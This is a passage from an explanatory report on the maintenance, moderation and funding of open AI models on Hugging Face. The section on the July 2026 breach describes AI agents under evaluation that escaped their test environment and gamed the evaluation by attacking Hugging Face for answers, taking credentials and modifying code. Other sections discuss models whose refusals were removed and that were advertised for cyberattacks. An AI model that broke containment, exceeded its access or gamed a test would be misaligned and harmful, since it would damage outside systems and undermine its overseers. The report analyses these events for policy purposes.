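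Chae and colleagues also describe a "hidden heritage" problem. Many developers train a model partly on another model's outputs but rarely disclose this in any standard way. Users then can't tell where the model's refusal behavior came from, or whether it might have inherited a fault from the other model.

Less popular models have worse model cards. *RiskRAG* (2025) reports that 64,000 of 450,000 cards had a section on risks in July 2024, but only 2,672 of those sections were unique. The rest were presumably copies, so a derivative's card may describe the risks of the original model as it was before the derivative's maker changed it.

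*Learning From the Best* (2026) cites a finding that the 1,000 most-downloaded models had better model cards than the bottom 1,000. Within their top 500, however, Chae and colleagues found that downloads explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how much the cards covered. The developer mattered more, with Meta and Google usually writing more about safety than Alibaba did for Qwen.

### Where the downloads go

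Longpre and colleagues studied Hugging Face's complete download records from June 2020 to August 2025. They found that 2,875 models, including image and speech models as well as language models, accounted for 49.6 percent of all downloads. If volunteers tested only those models, they would cover about half of all downloads. The rest are spread over more than 800,000 models, many of which may never get an outside test.

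Three groups that mainly repackage other people's models, for example by quantizing them, could spread fixes fastest because they accounted for over 22 percent of recent downloads. One of them, lmstudio-community, had 16.4 percent of the downloads of models less than a year old. If these groups promptly replaced their copies whenever a developer corrected a model, many users would get the fix without having to follow the developer's announcements, but a good fix could go unused if they didn't.

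### Do owners repair what people report?

Nobody seems to have counted how many reported faults in open models are fixed, or how long the fixes take. The closest evidence comes from studies of what owners change after uploading a model. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) summarizes two of them. One found that most maintenance improves a model rather than correcting a fault. The other found that owners mainly manage data and descriptions, and that as a model ages, changes to its weights become rarer relative to edits of its documentation and settings.

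That doesn't prove neglect, since some owners publish a successor instead of changing the old model. But a school that keeps using the old one doesn't benefit from the successor.

Malicious files get a quicker response because hardly anyone argues for keeping them. The hub disabled the five GGUF models with hidden malware within about a day of Malspark's report. Outside reports have also improved the hub's defenses. According to OODA Loop's *Hackers have uploaded thousands of malicious files to Hugging Face repository*, Hugging Face deleted a fake 23andMe model after a warning and added an outside company's scanner to the site.

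Even for ordinary software, a report doesn't guarantee a fix. CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of software flaws, describes a flaw in the code that loads models from Hugging Face. A malicious model could leave Python files on the user's disk even if the user refused to trust it, and a program might run them later. When CERT/CC published its notice, it knew of no patch and could only advise people to avoid untrusted models and clear out the folder containing the files.

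### The hub as moderator

When an owner won't fix a model, the hub can withdraw it. Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code, but it doesn't ban every model that lacks refusals. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026 the site had more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", about 0.2 percent of its 3 million models. The count relies on uploaders' tags, so it misses models whose makers removed the refusals without saying so.

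In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3, a powerful Chinese open model, that its uploader had advertised for cyberattacks. The same uploader still had another version without safeguards on the site, advertised in more general terms. The uploader claimed it refused only 7.5 percent of harmful requests. Other accounts openly offered models for cyberattacks. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

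A ban based on what a model is designed for is hard to apply, because the hub mostly has to judge that from the model's description. An uploader can delete a few words from it and keep the same weights.

There is a case for hosting such models. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, says most of the demand comes from legitimate research (何, 2026, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, roughly "Hugging Face found to host AI models for cyberattacks"). Weidmann has an interest in saying so and gives no figures. But Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey who worries about free distribution, agrees that unrestricted models help professionals investigate vulnerabilities.

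When Hugging Face was investigating a break-in in July, the commercial models it tried first refused to analyze the attacker's commands, so its staff used GLM-5.2 on their own servers. This is a good argument for open weights but a weaker one for removing safeguards, since the model they used was the developer's own release.

Woodward mainly objects that, although a determined criminal can remove a model's refusals without help, a public download makes the modified model available to everyone. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the possible benefits don't justify the risks. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make the technique possible, would like a compromise that lets people customize models without removing nearly all the limits.

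The hub could base its decisions on what a model can do instead of how its uploader describes it. Stokel-Walker cites tests by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12 percent of attempts. Removing the refusals from a model like that is far more dangerous than removing them from a 1-billion-parameter Llama. The hub couldn't test every upload thoroughly, but it could start with models that are derived from powerful models and have many downloads.

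### The breach of July 2026

Users trust the hub to deliver the files that the owner uploaded, and an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 tested that trust. The attackers were AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for their ability to find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents broke out of their isolated environment and targeted Hugging Face as a possible source of answers to the evaluation. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

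OpenAI's later technical report dates the main compromise to July 11–13. The agents got in through the system that processes datasets. The table combines the two companies' accounts of what the agents reached.

| Part of Hugging Face | What the agents did | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| Public models, datasets and apps | Uploaded and used datasets of their own | No evidence of tampering with other people's |
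| Customers' private content | Reached five datasets connected to the test | No other customer content accessed |
| Servers | Ran code on 41 dataset workers and got administrator-level access to a cluster | Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines |
| Private source code | Downloaded four repositories and modified one | No change merged or released |
| Credentials | Took keys to several internal services | Hugging Face replaced the affected keys |

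The count of five datasets comes from Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The finding about public models comes from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which adds that the company checked its published software packages and found them clean.

So the school's copy of Llama was almost certainly unaffected, but the agents could have done more. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that they were able to write to the source code, though no changed version was released. The agents also found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform. An attacker with a different aim might have used such accounts to replace popular models.

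Community scrutiny played little part in catching the agents. Hugging Face detected the break-in through its own monitoring. OpenAI's monitoring had flagged suspicious activity in its test environment on June 27, but staff decided the test could continue. Publicity helped afterward. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI got in touch the next day to ask whether its own data was affected. By July 20 the two companies had found the same stolen credentials in their separate investigations.

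Hugging Face has since closed the routes the agents used, tightened the controls on its servers and arranged for serious alerts to reach someone within minutes on any day of the week. It advised users to replace their access tokens. OpenAI shut down the research model, cut the test environment's internet access and reported the flaws in the package software to its maker. The maker could fix them by patching one product, which is much simpler than repairing a model with hundreds of derivatives.

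### Depending on one hub

The breach put so much at risk because so many people get their models from one site. Sharing a site also has advantages, because a single scan can cover millions of models, as Malspark's did, and a malicious file can be removed from the place where most people would find it. But one mistake can affect everyone who uses the site. TechRadar's *AI models could be attacked, flawed by this Hugging Face security issue* describes an earlier flaw in the hub's tool for converting models to safetensors, the safer file format. Attackers could have used the flaw to tamper with hosted models.

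A school can cheaply store its own copy of the model and the template, so that it can keep using them if the hub goes offline or removes the model.

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In the announcement, Huang promised that the hub would stay open to every model builder and that nobody would need Nvidia's chips to use it. He also offered Nvidia's engineers and infrastructure to improve reliability, safety and model evaluation. Hugging Face could use more people to test popular models and follow up on reports.

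The purchase also creates conflicts of interest. Nvidia has published over 500 models on the hub, more than any other contributor, so it would be moderating its own work and its competitors'. It also sells the hardware that runs these models, and strict moderation could mean fewer models and less demand for that hardware. Huang's promises don't cover how the hub will decide what to remove. If Nvidia published its rules, gave reasons for each removal and allowed appeals, outsiders could check whether it treats everyone alike.

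Nvidia has also released free software for keeping AI agents within limits. Nvidia says the software could have prevented the July breach if AI developers had been using it in their tests (Kobie, 2026, *Nvidia unveils safety platform that could have stopped Hugging Face attack*). It is meant to contain agents, so a school couldn't use it to check whether a downloaded model has a fault.

### Who pays for upkeep?

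Companies used to publish most of the models that people download, so they could pay for most of the upkeep. In Longpre and colleagues' data, models published by companies fell from 69 percent of downloads in the years up to 2022 to 37 percent in 2025. Models from individual users with no listed affiliation made up 39 percent in 2025, those from community groups 10 percent, universities 9 percent and nonprofits 5 percent. Nearly half of downloads are therefore of models published by individuals and community groups, many of whom are probably volunteers with no duty to maintain their models.

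A laboratory's reputation depends on its newest model, so it has more reason to repair that model than to keep retraining a small one from two years ago. University researchers can find faults, but they get credit for publishing a discovery and rarely for maintaining the repair. Foundations and nonprofits can pay for shared work that no single user would fund, as ROOST does with safety classifiers and policies.

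Some software companies offer bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws. These work best when one organization owns the product and can confirm and fix the flaw. Meta could offer one for Llama, but a volunteer who quantizes Llama for free probably couldn't. A bounty from Meta also wouldn't pay a teacher who fine-tuned a version of Llama to repeat the fine-tuning.

Routine testing would be a cheaper place to start. Assuming a standard set of safety tests takes two hours per model on a processor that costs $3 an hour, the computing time to test the 1,000 most popular small language models would cost about $6,000. Most of the expense would be paying people to check doubtful answers, contact the owners, and test again after each repair.
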